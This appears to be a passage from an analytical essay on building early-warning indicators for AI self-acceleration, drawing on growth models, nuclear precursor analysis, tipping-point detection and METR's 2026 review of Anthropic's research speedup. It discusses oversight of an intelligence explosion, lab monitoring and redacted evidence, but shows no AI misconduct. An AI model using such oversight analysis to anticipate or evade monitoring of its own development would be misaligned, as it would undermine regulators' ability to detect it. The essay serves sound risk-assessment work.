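Adding simulated accelerations to data is a good way to set a threshold for one indicator, but it can't show how much weight each indicator should get. The weights depend on how far self-acceleration would move each indicator, and the analyst has to choose those amounts when she runs the simulation. If she speeds up every series equally, for example, she is assuming that all the indicators respond equally.

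A growth model, a set of equations for how research produces better AI, can calculate these responses. The analyst runs it thousands of times with different parameter values. She converts each run into the readings a regulator would see, with realistic noise and delays, and marks every quarter 1 or 0. She can then fit a logistic regression to these simulated histories as she would to past banking crises. She can also rerun each history with AI's contribution to research switched off to see how much automation speeds up progress, a comparison that real data can't provide.

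Epidemiologists have used a similar method. *in silico Surveillance* (Lewis, Eubank and colleagues, 2013) modelled the people, places and daily activities of the Boston area, generated 100 years of flu-like illness, and used these records to test six surveillance systems. Researchers can check such a model against past flu epidemics, but there is no past intelligence explosion to check a simulated one against.

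Converting a simulation's output into indicator readings can add errors. Ho and colleagues give a formula that predicts an AI model's time horizon from its capability and accounts for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. An analyst could use it to generate both capability and time horizon readings from one simulated trend. But the two indicators would then move together even if a real acceleration would affect them differently, so the weights would be fitted as if one indicator largely repeated the other.

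### Which indicators move first

The simplest growth models depend on one number, r, which is how many times AI software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Once AI does all of the research, the feedback loop speeds up if r is above 1 and fades if r is below 1. Each doubling of software quality then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one.

Forethought considers a case in which the first doubling after full automation takes a month, compared with about six months today. If r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. If r is 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Both cases begin with a sixfold speed-up, so a trigger set to detect a doubling in the pace of progress could fire in either. Only the later doublings show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. Even if r is 0.7, progress stays faster than today's pace for well over a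 year.

Forethought puts r between about 0.5 and 2 when the stock of chips is fixed. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) give a roughly 50 percent chance that software improvements alone would sustain an acceleration. A set of simulated histories based on these estimates would therefore include many with a sustained acceleration and many without one. Forethought suggests looking for early signs in the pace of software progress, scores on AI research tasks and the productivity of a company's staff. Chip purchases would give no warning because the model holds the number of chips constant.

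The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has a more definite sequence. First, AI systems take over coding. The model predicts the timing of this largely from METR's time horizons. AI systems then catch up with the best human researchers in "research taste", the ability to choose directions, select experiments and learn from the results. In the last stage, AI does all of the research, and its capabilities either explode or level off until more chips arrive.

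This sequence would make fixed weights a poor choice. Coding indicators would move first and should get a large weight early on. Once AI does all the coding, further improvement at it matters less and less because the supply of chips limits how many experiments the company can run. The pace then depends mainly on research taste, so an index that still gave most of its weight to coding would mostly measure a stage that was already over.

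Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a condition for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. Three quantities multiplied together must exceed 1:

return to research × extra research effort from better AI × extra capability from better algorithms > 1

The first is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1 because efficiency and effort both roughly triple each year. They estimate the third at 6.5, with capability measured by the ECI. The second must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional ECI point has to increase research effort by more than about 15 percent.

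For comparison, Anthropic's engineers reported working four times as fast with models that scored 16 points higher than one from early 2025. That is a compounded gain of about 9 percent per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

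Research effort gained per ECI point is an unusually attractive indicator because its threshold comes from theory instead of past cases. But the threshold depends on estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency and research effort grow. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent. The estimated gain of 9 percent per ECI point would then exceed the threshold.

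Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making models run more efficiently. AI's skills in coding and mathematics could therefore accelerate while its broader skills and the economy do not. If so, benchmarks and internal research measures would be better early indicators than revenue.

The simulation could also produce "growth spurts" that soon end. Suppose training a model has two steps that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times as efficient makes the whole process 1.8 times as efficient, but further improvements to it can't make the whole process more than twice as efficient. A trigger could fire during such a spurt even though the feedback loop was about to stall.

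METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives very different results. In its median run, AI does more than 99 percent of AI research by late 2032. In most runs, research output reaches 300 to 3,000 times today's level by 2035. Yet in the plotted runs, the efficiency of AI software grows more slowly than exponentially, because each improvement needs so much more research than the last. A trigger that requires the growth rate of capabilities to double might therefore never fire.

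| Model | Moves early | Moves later or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Scores on research tasks, staff productivity | Chip purchases stay constant |
| AI Futures Project | Coding ability, including time horizons | Research taste |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Skills whose results are cheap to check | Broad skills and economic output |
| METR | Share of research that AI does | Growth rate of software efficiency may not rise |

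### Detectors trained on simulated tipping points

Training a detector on simulations could work in principle. Researchers have done it for tipping points, where a system such as a climate or an animal population shifts abruptly from one state to another. Deb, Sidheekh and colleagues (2022) report in *Machine learning methods trained on simple models can predict critical transitions* that their neural network, trained on simple theoretical models, reliably predicted real transitions, from rapid climate changes to the collapse of ecological populations.

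Bury, Dylewsky and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting discrete-time bifurcations with deep learning*, extended the method to systems that change in steps instead of continuously. They trained a detector to recognise five kinds of transition and tested it on simulations from physiology, economics and ecology, and on experimental data.

The method can work because very different systems may behave alike shortly before they tip. A common sign is slower and slower recovery from small disturbances. *Universal early warning signals of phase transitions in climate systems* (Dylewsky, Lenton and colleagues, 2023) describes such signs as generic, so a network can learn them from a simulated lake and recognise them in a real ice sheet.

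The growth models of AI give no reason to expect a shared sign of this kind. When r passes 1, doublings start to get shorter instead of longer, but AI progress has no stable state to return to before then. AI data are also irregular, because new records arrive only when companies release models. Zhuge, Li and Chen (2025) note in *Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points* that the widely used methods based on tipping-point theory can't handle irregular series, and they developed a detector to address this. Most importantly, these researchers could test their detectors on real transitions, while a detector trained on a simulated intelligence explosion would have to be used without that test.

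### Weights that inherit their model

The weights of a composite fitted to simulated histories reflect the modeller's assumptions. If coding is automated first in the model, coding indicators get large early weights. Testing those weights on more runs of the same model will seem to confirm them, but those runs contain no new information about the world. This circularity is the main objection to the method, and generating more histories would not remove it.

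The models' forecasts depend heavily on their assumptions. The AI Futures Project says that only some of its parameter values are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. When it revised its model in December 2025, it pushed back its forecast for fully automated coding by about three to five years, more because of changes to the model than new evidence. METR points out that changing one of the model's 33 parameters, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, can move that date from 2028 to 2049.

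METR's own model has only eight parameters, which makes it easier to see which assumptions matter. But METR thinks a backtest probably isn't feasible for it either, because AI did very little of the research before 2025. Historical data is therefore of little use in judging which model's simulated histories to trust more.

The best reply to the objection is to use several rival models and keep only the weights that work in all of them. An analyst can fit weights to histories from one model, test them on histories from another, and swap the models. She can also compare likelihood ratios directly, as in this invented example.

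| Reading | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump in coding scores | 6 | 2 | 0.7 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| Faster research with the same chips | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 2.5 |

The averages are similar, but faster research is evidence for self-acceleration in every model, while a jump in coding scores is evidence against it in Model C. A cautious regulator could drop the coding scores and give faster research a ratio of 2.5, or about 4 decibans. This approach would be somewhat slower if Model A were right, but it would not depend on Model A being right.

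This only helps if the models are really different. METR based its model on the one from the AI Futures Project. Cunningham and colleagues build on work by Tom Davidson, who also co-wrote both of the Forethought analyses. All of these models start from a fixed set of research tasks and assume that software improvements get harder to find. None represents the fourth theory from CSET's workshop, in which automation keeps creating new work that only people can do. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent models, and someone who doubts that an intelligence explosion will happen should build at least one of the models.

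## Evidence from precursors and similar events

Unlike a simulated history, which contains only what its modeller put into it, a real event can reveal something new. No past event was an intelligence explosion, but two kinds might serve as substitutes. Precursors complete part of the path to an intelligence explosion, and similar events are accelerations that had different causes.

### Near misses at nuclear power plants

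Nuclear regulators also have to judge the risk of something that almost never happens. In 1978, a committee reviewing an early study of reactor risk urged the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to make more use of operating experience, including precursors. The NRC set up a programme to do this the following year. The agency counts an event as a precursor if further failures could have turned it into severe damage to the reactor core.

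Analysts place each incident on an event tree. The tree starts with a problem, such as a plant losing its power supply from the grid, and branches wherever a safety system could work or fail. Some paths end in core damage. According to NRC (1999), analysts map the failures that occurred onto these paths and calculate a conditional probability of core damage. In effect, they treat whatever failed as certain to fail and give everything else its usual chance of failing.

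For example, a plant that loses grid power might have two emergency generators and a steam-driven pump. Suppose there is a 0.2 percent chance that both generators fail, a 5 percent chance that the pump fails too, and a 10 percent chance that nobody restores power in time. The conditional probability of core damage is then:

0.002 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

If one generator is already out for repair, the plant depends on the other, which might have a 4 percent chance of failing. The probability rises to 0.04 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 1 in 5,000. The same loss of power is 20 times as dangerous because one more step in the path had already occurred.

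Analysts use a second measure when equipment was broken but the plant never needed it. If the generator was broken for three months, and the plant has a 1 percent chance of losing grid power in that time, the broken generator added 0.01 × (0.0002 − 0.00001), or about 2 in a million, to the probability of core damage. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) classifies such a condition as a precursor if it adds at least 1 in a million to that probability, and as a "significant" precursor if it adds at least 1 in 1,000. The NRC reports significant precursors to Congress.

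The programme starts with reports that federal rules require plant operators to submit, most of which turn out not to involve precursors. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) describes 165 reports in 2024. An initial screening removed 141, and nine of the remaining 24 were precursors. A tenth precursor came from an inspection finding.

The threshold also depends on the plant. When one of the South Texas reactors lost grid power in July 2024, the conditional probability was 4 in a million, and the NRC counted the event as a precursor. A transformer fire at Waterford had a probability of 6 in a million but did not count, because the threshold for events of that type at Waterford is 18 in a million. That threshold is the plant's risk from a particular serious loss of cooling, if that risk exceeds 1 in a million. AI companies might similarly need separate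 baselines, since the same reading could be routine at one and alarming at another.

The results for the past decade are a reason not to use equal weights. The NRC identified 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, and two of them account for about 65 percent of the total risk. An index that counted every precursor equally would give those two less than 3 percent of the weight. The NRC tracks the number of precursors and also keeps an index that adds up their risk.

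### Whether the estimates were right

Plants change, so an early estimate can soon be out of date. The NRC sent out its draft analysis of events from 1982 and 1983 more than a decade later, and noted that later changes to plants might have made such events much less likely or even impossible. The models can also be out of date. NRC's *Transmittal of Preliminary ASP Analysis of Palo Verde 2 Event*, which concerns an incident in 1993, says that the basic models left out some safety equipment and procedures that operators had added in recent years. Leaving out a working backup makes the calculated probability too high.

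Experience since then is a weak check on the absolute numbers. The two largest precursors of the past decade each had at least a 1 in 10,000 probability of leading to core damage, so the total for all 74 was at least 3 in 10,000. No American commercial reactor suffered core damage in that decade, but that outcome would have had a probability of about 97 percent even if the real total had been a hundred times that minimum.

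The estimates are more credible than this suggests, because operators can check many of the links. Generators fail during tests, plants lose grid power, and valves stick often enough to measure how frequently each happens. The NRC can therefore estimate much of the path to core damage without observing core damage. The tree may still omit a path, or failures that look independent may have a common cause.

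### The steps to an intelligence explosion

An analyst could describe the path to an intelligence explosion in four steps. AI systems first automate coding, and then research tasks. Next, AI progress becomes faster at fixed compute (the same supply of chips), which is self-acceleration. Finally, the gain compounds.

| Link | Evidence by November 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Coding automated | Several leading companies say AI writes most of their new code | Largely complete, though people still direct the work |
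| Research tasks automated | AI mainly assists Anthropic's researchers | Partly complete |
| Faster progress at fixed compute | Progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast, but not with a fixed supply of chips | Faster progress observed, but not at fixed compute |
| Gain compounding | No series of ever-shorter doublings | Not observed |

The evidence on research tasks comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR found that AI speeds up research at Anthropic mainly by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more (quoted by thezvi). It also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's summary in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

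Whether progress is faster at fixed compute is harder to determine. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. But researchers also use chips to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the pace of software progress depends on both research labour and the computing power for research:

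software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

In this model, doubling the labour speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.46 if research compute stays the same, but by a factor of 2 if compute also doubles. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would have a strong incentive to buy them more compute. He calculates that the extra compute would reduce AI's share of the acceleration from METR's estimate of 80 percent to less than half. His argument depends partly on Anthropic's incentives and could be checked against the company's actual research compute.

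Compounding would show only in later doublings, which should take less and less time without a matching increase in chips. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about bottlenecks several times as it received more data. Not finding a bottleneck is some reason to expect compounding, but it doesn't show that compounding is happening.

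### What a completed link is worth

The chain can supply the numerator of the likelihood ratio, which past quarters can't. If an intelligence explosion requires a given link, the probability of seeing that link complete during an explosion is 1. The ratio is then 1 divided by the probability that the link would be complete without an explosion.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is an 80 percent chance that AI will automate coding. If it does, she gives a 50 percent chance that it also automates research tasks. Given that, she puts 50 percent on this speeding up progress at fixed compute, and if it does, 40 percent on the gain compounding. Multiplying the four probabilities gives an 8 percent chance of an intelligence explosion.

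| Links complete | Probability of an intelligence explosion | Likelihood ratio of the latest link |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | – |
| Coding | 10% | 1.3 |
| Coding and research tasks | 20% | 2.25 |
| Coding, research tasks and faster progress | 40% | 2.7 |

She gives automated coding little weight because she expected it anyway. Her calculation is the same as the NRC's, but her branch probabilities are guesses. The NRC has many trials because a generator can fail, go back into service and fail again, whereas coding automation happens once at each company and probably stays in place. The few leading companies also use similar methods, so even several cases would not be independent.

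The links may also occur out of order. Progress at Anthropic has already sped up although AI has taken over only part of the research, so an event tree with yes-or-no branches fits poorly. A link might also be unnecessary. If a few brilliant ideas from an AI system could start an explosion while people still wrote much of the code, the first link's ratio would be lower than the one in the table.

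A regulator could still borrow the reporting system. For example, companies could report every training improvement that an AI system found and tested without human help, and analysts could decide which link each report concerned. Someone outside the company would need to receive the full reports. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outside analysts can't yet place even the most closely examined company on the chain with much confidence.

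### Accelerations with other causes

The computing power used to train AI models began to grow much faster around 2010. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) covers 121 notable systems from 1952 to 2022. Training compute doubled every 17 to 29 months before deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) took off, and every 4 to 9 months afterwards. Growth therefore became about two to seven times as fast, and the faster pace lasted at least until the end of the data.

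The researchers found no visible break between the two periods, and their results barely change if the deep learning era starts in 2012 instead of 2010. A trigger based on sudden jumps might therefore have missed one of the largest accelerations in the field's history. Individual systems also scattered widely around the trend. If the systems from 2010 to 2022 were spread evenly over those years, the reported fit implies that the faster growth took about three years to shift a typical system by more than this scatter.

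Growth in training compute is useful for testing how well a detector handles gradual change, but it does not show how long self-acceleration would last. Training compute can grow for years through higher spending and better chips, without AI contributing any research.

Systems that learn by playing against themselves look more like a feedback loop. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) started with random moves in the board game Go and used no human games. It searched ahead to find better moves than its neural network would have chosen, trained the network to imitate them, and searched again with the improved network. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Its playing strength rose steeply at first and then levelled off.

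AlphaGo Zero's training shows that a system that produces its own training data can improve very quickly and then slow down. A regulator who saw only the early gains would have had no good reason to assume they would continue. But Go has fixed rules, and a computer can play millions of games and score each one perfectly, while an experiment in AI research may take weeks and give an ambiguous result. AlphaGo Zero also improved only at Go, using a learning method that people designed and that it did not redesign.

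The compute acceleration lasted at least a decade, while AlphaGo Zero's rapid gains lasted days, so the two cases give a regulator almost no basis for predicting how long AI self-acceleration would last.

### How often technological trends jump

A larger collection of cases might at least show how often trends break. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology and measured each by how many years of progress at the previous rate it equaled. It classed jumps of 10 to 100 years as moderate discontinuities and jumps of at least 100 years as large ones.

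| What AI Impacts counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Case studies | 21 |
| Trends investigated | 38 |
| Trends with a discontinuity of at least 10 years | 20 |
| Trends with a discontinuity of at least 100 years | 15 |
| Discontinuities of at least 10 years | 88 |
| Of these, at least 100 years | 39 |

These counts include many jumps that are less clear. Grace (2020), reporting on the same research, counts only ten events that caused large discontinuities that were also "robust", meaning they clearly departed from the earlier trend. Another five caused robust discontinuities of 10 to 100 years.

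The sample is also far from random. AI Impacts (2019) collected about ninety suggestions of possible discontinuities, partly by asking on Facebook and Quora. The project chose trends that seemed likely to contain large jumps, so its results are only a "loose upper bound" on how common such jumps are (AI Impacts, 2015). AI Impacts found a large, robust discontinuity in 32 percent of trends. The forum post *a prior for technological discontinuities* compares this with a separate count of 50 technologies, 12 of which had a "big" discontinuity. A comment on the post supposes that a third of those 12 would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which would make the share 8 percent.

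These shares could inform the starting probability, but they must first be converted to yearly rates. If each trend covered a century, 32 percent would correspond to about 0.4 percent a year and 8 percent to less than 0.1 percent. In an earlier example, two independent indicators raised a starting probability of 5 percent to 39 percent. The same indicators would raise these yearly probabilities to about 4 percent and 1 percent. The century is a made-up figure, though, and a shorter typical record would give higher rates.

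These technologies are also a poor analogy for self-acceleration. None of them took over its own development, and AI Impacts measured jumps rather than changes in the rate of growth. A company that doubled its pace would be only one year ahead of its old trend after a year, and would need ten years to get ten years ahead. At the ECI's old rate of 8 points a year, a moderate discontinuity would require an instant gain of 80 points, more than three times the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Self-acceleration could therefore be well under way without appearing in such a count, although a full intelligence explosion might qualify.

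### Choosing cases by how they ended

*Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) shows how choosing indicators because they moved before historical jumps can go wrong, even when the signal in the chosen cases is real. For example, an analyst might give research spending a large weight because it rose before nearly every jump.

The prosecutor's fallacy is to confuse the probability of the evidence if someone is innocent with the probability that the person is innocent given the evidence. In a 1968 case before the California Supreme Court, an expert had testified that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description. Boettiger and Hastings point out that in a city of millions, several innocent people might still match.

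They tested a similar mistake on ecological tipping points. Because a population recovers more slowly from disturbances as it approaches a tipping point, its size should vary more (rising variance) and each count should resemble the previous one more closely (rising autocorrelation). They simulated populations that were not approaching a tipping point. Birth and death rates followed the same rules throughout, but a population that fell below a critical size by chance would die out.

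This happened in 266 runs. Boettiger and Hastings calculated both signals in a moving window over the period just before each collapse and measured whether they tended to rise. The signals rose more often than in a random sample of all the runs, so they seemed to indicate a tipping point that did not exist. The same bias appeared in a second model.

The bias arises because a population that dies out by chance must fall a long way in a short time. That fall raises the variance and makes successive counts more alike. Most populations that start to fall recover, but an analyst who selects only populations that collapsed never sees the recoveries.

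The same thing could happen with AI indicators. Suppose that none of 200 technologies has a lasting acceleration, but 30 have an unusually good run of new products by luck. In six of those cases the luck continues, and historians later call the result a breakthrough. An analyst who studies only those six finds a good run before 100 percent of them. She divides that by the 15 percent of all technologies that had such a run and gets a likelihood ratio of 6.7. But her six cases were also luck, so they provide no evidence of how often a good run would accompany a lasting acceleration, and the true ratio could be 1.

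The nuclear programme largely avoids this error because operators report incidents regardless of how they end. A study of AI-like accelerations could do the same by choosing cases according to how they began, for example by including every field in which machines took over a large part of the research work, whether or not the field then sped up. Boettiger and Hastings prefer experiments with many copies of the same system, which ecologists can run in a laboratory. They also fitted a model of a specific kind of tipping point to their data. It gave no false signal in any of the 266 collapses, but they caution that this method may also be subject to the bias.

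Warning signals drawn from a fair selection of cases might still not work elsewhere. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies whole classes of systems that always show warning signals but never tip. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O’Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) reports that result for one of the field's standard examples. *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* (Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos, 2013) shows the opposite failure, in which a system collapses without the usual signals. Whether a signal appears depends on the system's mathematical structure, which Boerlijst and colleagues say researchers often learn only after the system has collapsed. The rival models of AI growth differ in exactly this structure.

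## Measurements inside Anthropic in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's own research between October 2025 and October 2026 is the closest thing to a real case of self-acceleration. METR examined it from 12 August to 29 October 2026. In its assessment of 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. An analyst who accepts both conclusions can label a few quarters as 1 for the first time.

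### What METR could see

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's effort at about two and a half full-time people, who held about 15 interviews with staff. According to METR's summary, quoted by thezvi, METR also received benchmark scores for unreleased models, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, training compute in many areas, headcount, spending on AI agents and surveys of individual teams. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR did not try out the unreleased models itself.

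Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive. Midway through, it also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. The check could have helped show whether AI caused any speedup, since moving chips from safety to capabilities work might speed up progress too.

METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens (model usage), which METR used mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

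### The benchmark estimate

METR's main public measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's comparison that one year brought as much progress as the two years from October 2023 to October 2025. For unreleased models, METR replaced the release date with the day most employees could start using them.

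The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or from the assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, which partly determines what a point on the index means. For example, three models released a year apart might master tasks at difficulty levels 100, 110 and 120, which looks like steady progress. If the tasks at the upper end are twice as far apart as the analyst assumed, the levels should be 100, 110 and 130, and the pace has doubled. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions behind METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 times fit the data about equally well. The benchmark scores alone therefore can't rule out that Anthropic has hardly accelerated.

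Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible reasons why the estimate drops from 1.9 to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, in which case the low starting point inflated the 1.9 estimate. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case 1.9 could still be right.

The estimate has also risen quickly. According to thezvi, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR's report. The documentation for Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, gave 1.7. Infobae attributes the difference between 1.7 and METR's 1.9 to new unreleased models in METR's data. A trigger set at 1.8 would therefore have fired in METR's analysis but not in Anthropic's, only because METR had more recent data.

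### How METR weighted its evidence

METR did not publish numerical weights, but its wording shows how much it relied on different kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it suggested | How METR treated it |
|---|---|---|
| AECI scores | Growth at 1.9 times the earlier rate | Main public estimate, with a range of alternatives |
| Training compute | Faster scaling did not cause the acceleration | Confident |
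| Interviews | AI assistance speeds up research | Consistent with a doubling, but hard to interpret |
| Polls on Slack, the company's chat service | Staff are 12 times as productive | Very weak evidence |
| Intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts | Redacted | Includes much of the most informative evidence |

In the polls, employees voted with emoji reactions on how much faster the most capable internal model made their own work. METR discounted the answers because employees had put little effort into them, and because speeding up employees' own work does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

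Tadepalli's formula from the previous section, in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55, gives a rough estimate of the gap. With research compute unchanged, twelve times the labour would make progress 3.9 times as fast, while a 1.9-fold speed-up would need only about 3.2 times the labour. Either the employees overstated their gains by a factor of nearly four, or much of what they gained did not improve the models.

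In likelihood-ratio terms, the polls are weak evidence because enthusiastic employees might well vote for a number like 12 whether their company had sped up by a factor of 1.3 or 2. Changes in the polls could be more informative than their level. The Indian Express reports that the October figure was double the one employees gave for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If they exaggerated by the same factor both times, their productivity really doubled in those months. But a quick emoji vote gives little reason to assume that the exaggeration stayed the same.

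METR's prior expectations also affected the result. METR explains that a large acceleration would be surprising because research has diminishing returns and progress depends on scaling up compute, so other inputs would have to grow very fast to compensate. Most of the team now believes in a speed-up by a factor of about two, but some disagreed, and the team would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. This range is about as wide as the one from the alternative benchmark analyses, so the confidential evidence seems to have made a doubling more believable without determining the speed-up precisely.

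METR's conclusion is in effect a composite weighted by expert judgement. Because METR could not publish most of its best evidence, an outsider can't tell how much each part counted, and a regulator can't apply the same weights to another company. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. By that reasoning, a company is less likely to publish an indicator the more it reveals about the cause of an acceleration.

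### Earlier staff surveys

Anthropic had relied on its staff's impressions before. In its February 2026 risk report, it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research, and cited an internal survey on how employees used the model. METR objected in May that the survey showed little about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. It added that its earlier work had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative.

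METR said it would probably have rejected the report's conclusion if it had seen only the report. It agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key area. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report also relied substantially on unpublished evidence, some of which METR had seen in other collaborations. METR also criticised the argument for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research considerably before automating all of it.

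METR has therefore discounted staff impressions both when they suggested a low risk and when they suggested a large speed-up. This consistency matters because an analyst who weighted surveys heavily only when they agreed with her would learn nothing from them.

The surveys are also hard to compare with each other. In August 2025, 132 Anthropic engineers took part in a study of how AI was changing their work. Shibu (2025) reports in *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* that they could fully delegate up to 20 percent of their tasks, mainly tedious ones. A forum post by wunan cites one of the company's model reports, in which heavy users gave a median speed-up of 2 and a mean of more than 3. A mean so far above the median suggests that a few people gave very high numbers. The twelvefold figure is also an average, so a few high answers may have raised it too.

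Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this should mean the company would be indifferent between having its AI systems and having no AI but technical staff who did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The post describes a gain of that size as very unlikely. By contrast, respondents in METR's survey of technical workers estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later.

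Output data avoid the problem of self-reports, but they also need interpretation. Kwa inferred from an eightfold rise in merged code that Anthropic's researchers had more than doubled their output. A reader commenting on Kwa's post considered the case where research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. If the other work used to take half of researchers' time, even instant coding could only double the amount of code, because the other work would then take all their time. An eightfold rise therefore means either that AI sped up the other work too, or that researchers now write much more code for each idea. In the second case, much of the extra code may be worth little.

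### The R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of its AI research Claude does. The index rates work by its level of automation, and at level 4 Claude leads the work under human supervision. The share of work that Claude leads rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

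Combining such ratings into a share requires deciding how much each piece of work counts. Suppose that in one week Claude leads eight small coding tasks and people make two decisions about how to train the next model. If every item counts equally, Claude leads 80 percent of the work. If each decision counts as much as 16 coding tasks, Claude leads 20 percent. The index therefore depends on its own choice of weights, and a regulator who added it to a composite would also be adopting those weights.

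The share of work above a cutoff can also rise very fast while automation advances steadily. If automation levels across the work followed a bell curve, the share would rise from 1 to 26 percent when the curve shifted by about 1.7 standard deviations. The same shift over the next six months would bring the share to 85 percent, and another would bring it above 99. The index would seem to surge and then stall even though automation advanced at a constant pace.

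According to thezvi, Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research in mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Even then, the few percent of the work that people still do could delay progress.

When models rate the work, a newer model might give the same work higher ratings, which would raise the index without any change in the research. Anthropic could test for this by having the same model rate both February's and August's work, and by having people rate a sample from each month.

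### Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold

In its public August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa describes a less certain private version. Its central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered an overall factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

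In its review, METR found it plausible that the models of 15 July had crossed the early warning threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from them were low.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5 percent, far too small for anyone to measure. If METR's October interval is treated as a rough probability distribution, the chance that the true figure is above 2 is about 40 percent. Under the earlier rule for when to respond, that justifies a response if a miss is more than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. According to Rodriguez, the responses are mainly better protection against theft of the models and closer monitoring of AI development inside the company. These are useful even if the alarm is false, so the case for responding is reasonably strong whether the true figure is 1.9 or 2.1.

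Part of the dispute may come from people answering different questions. Anthropic's policy sets the threshold at a doubling of progress with AI as a substantial cause, which is different from AI alone doubling it. If total progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI causes 80 percent of the acceleration, as METR guesses, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have made progress 1.72 times as fast. If total progress were 2.2 times as fast, the figure for AI alone would be 1.96. In that case, Anthropic could truthfully say that AI had not doubled its research speed, even though it had crossed its own threshold.

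Anthropic's policy uses the fastest sustained earlier rate as its baseline. If Anthropic had sustained a faster pace before METR's baseline period, the figure under its policy would be lower than 1.9.

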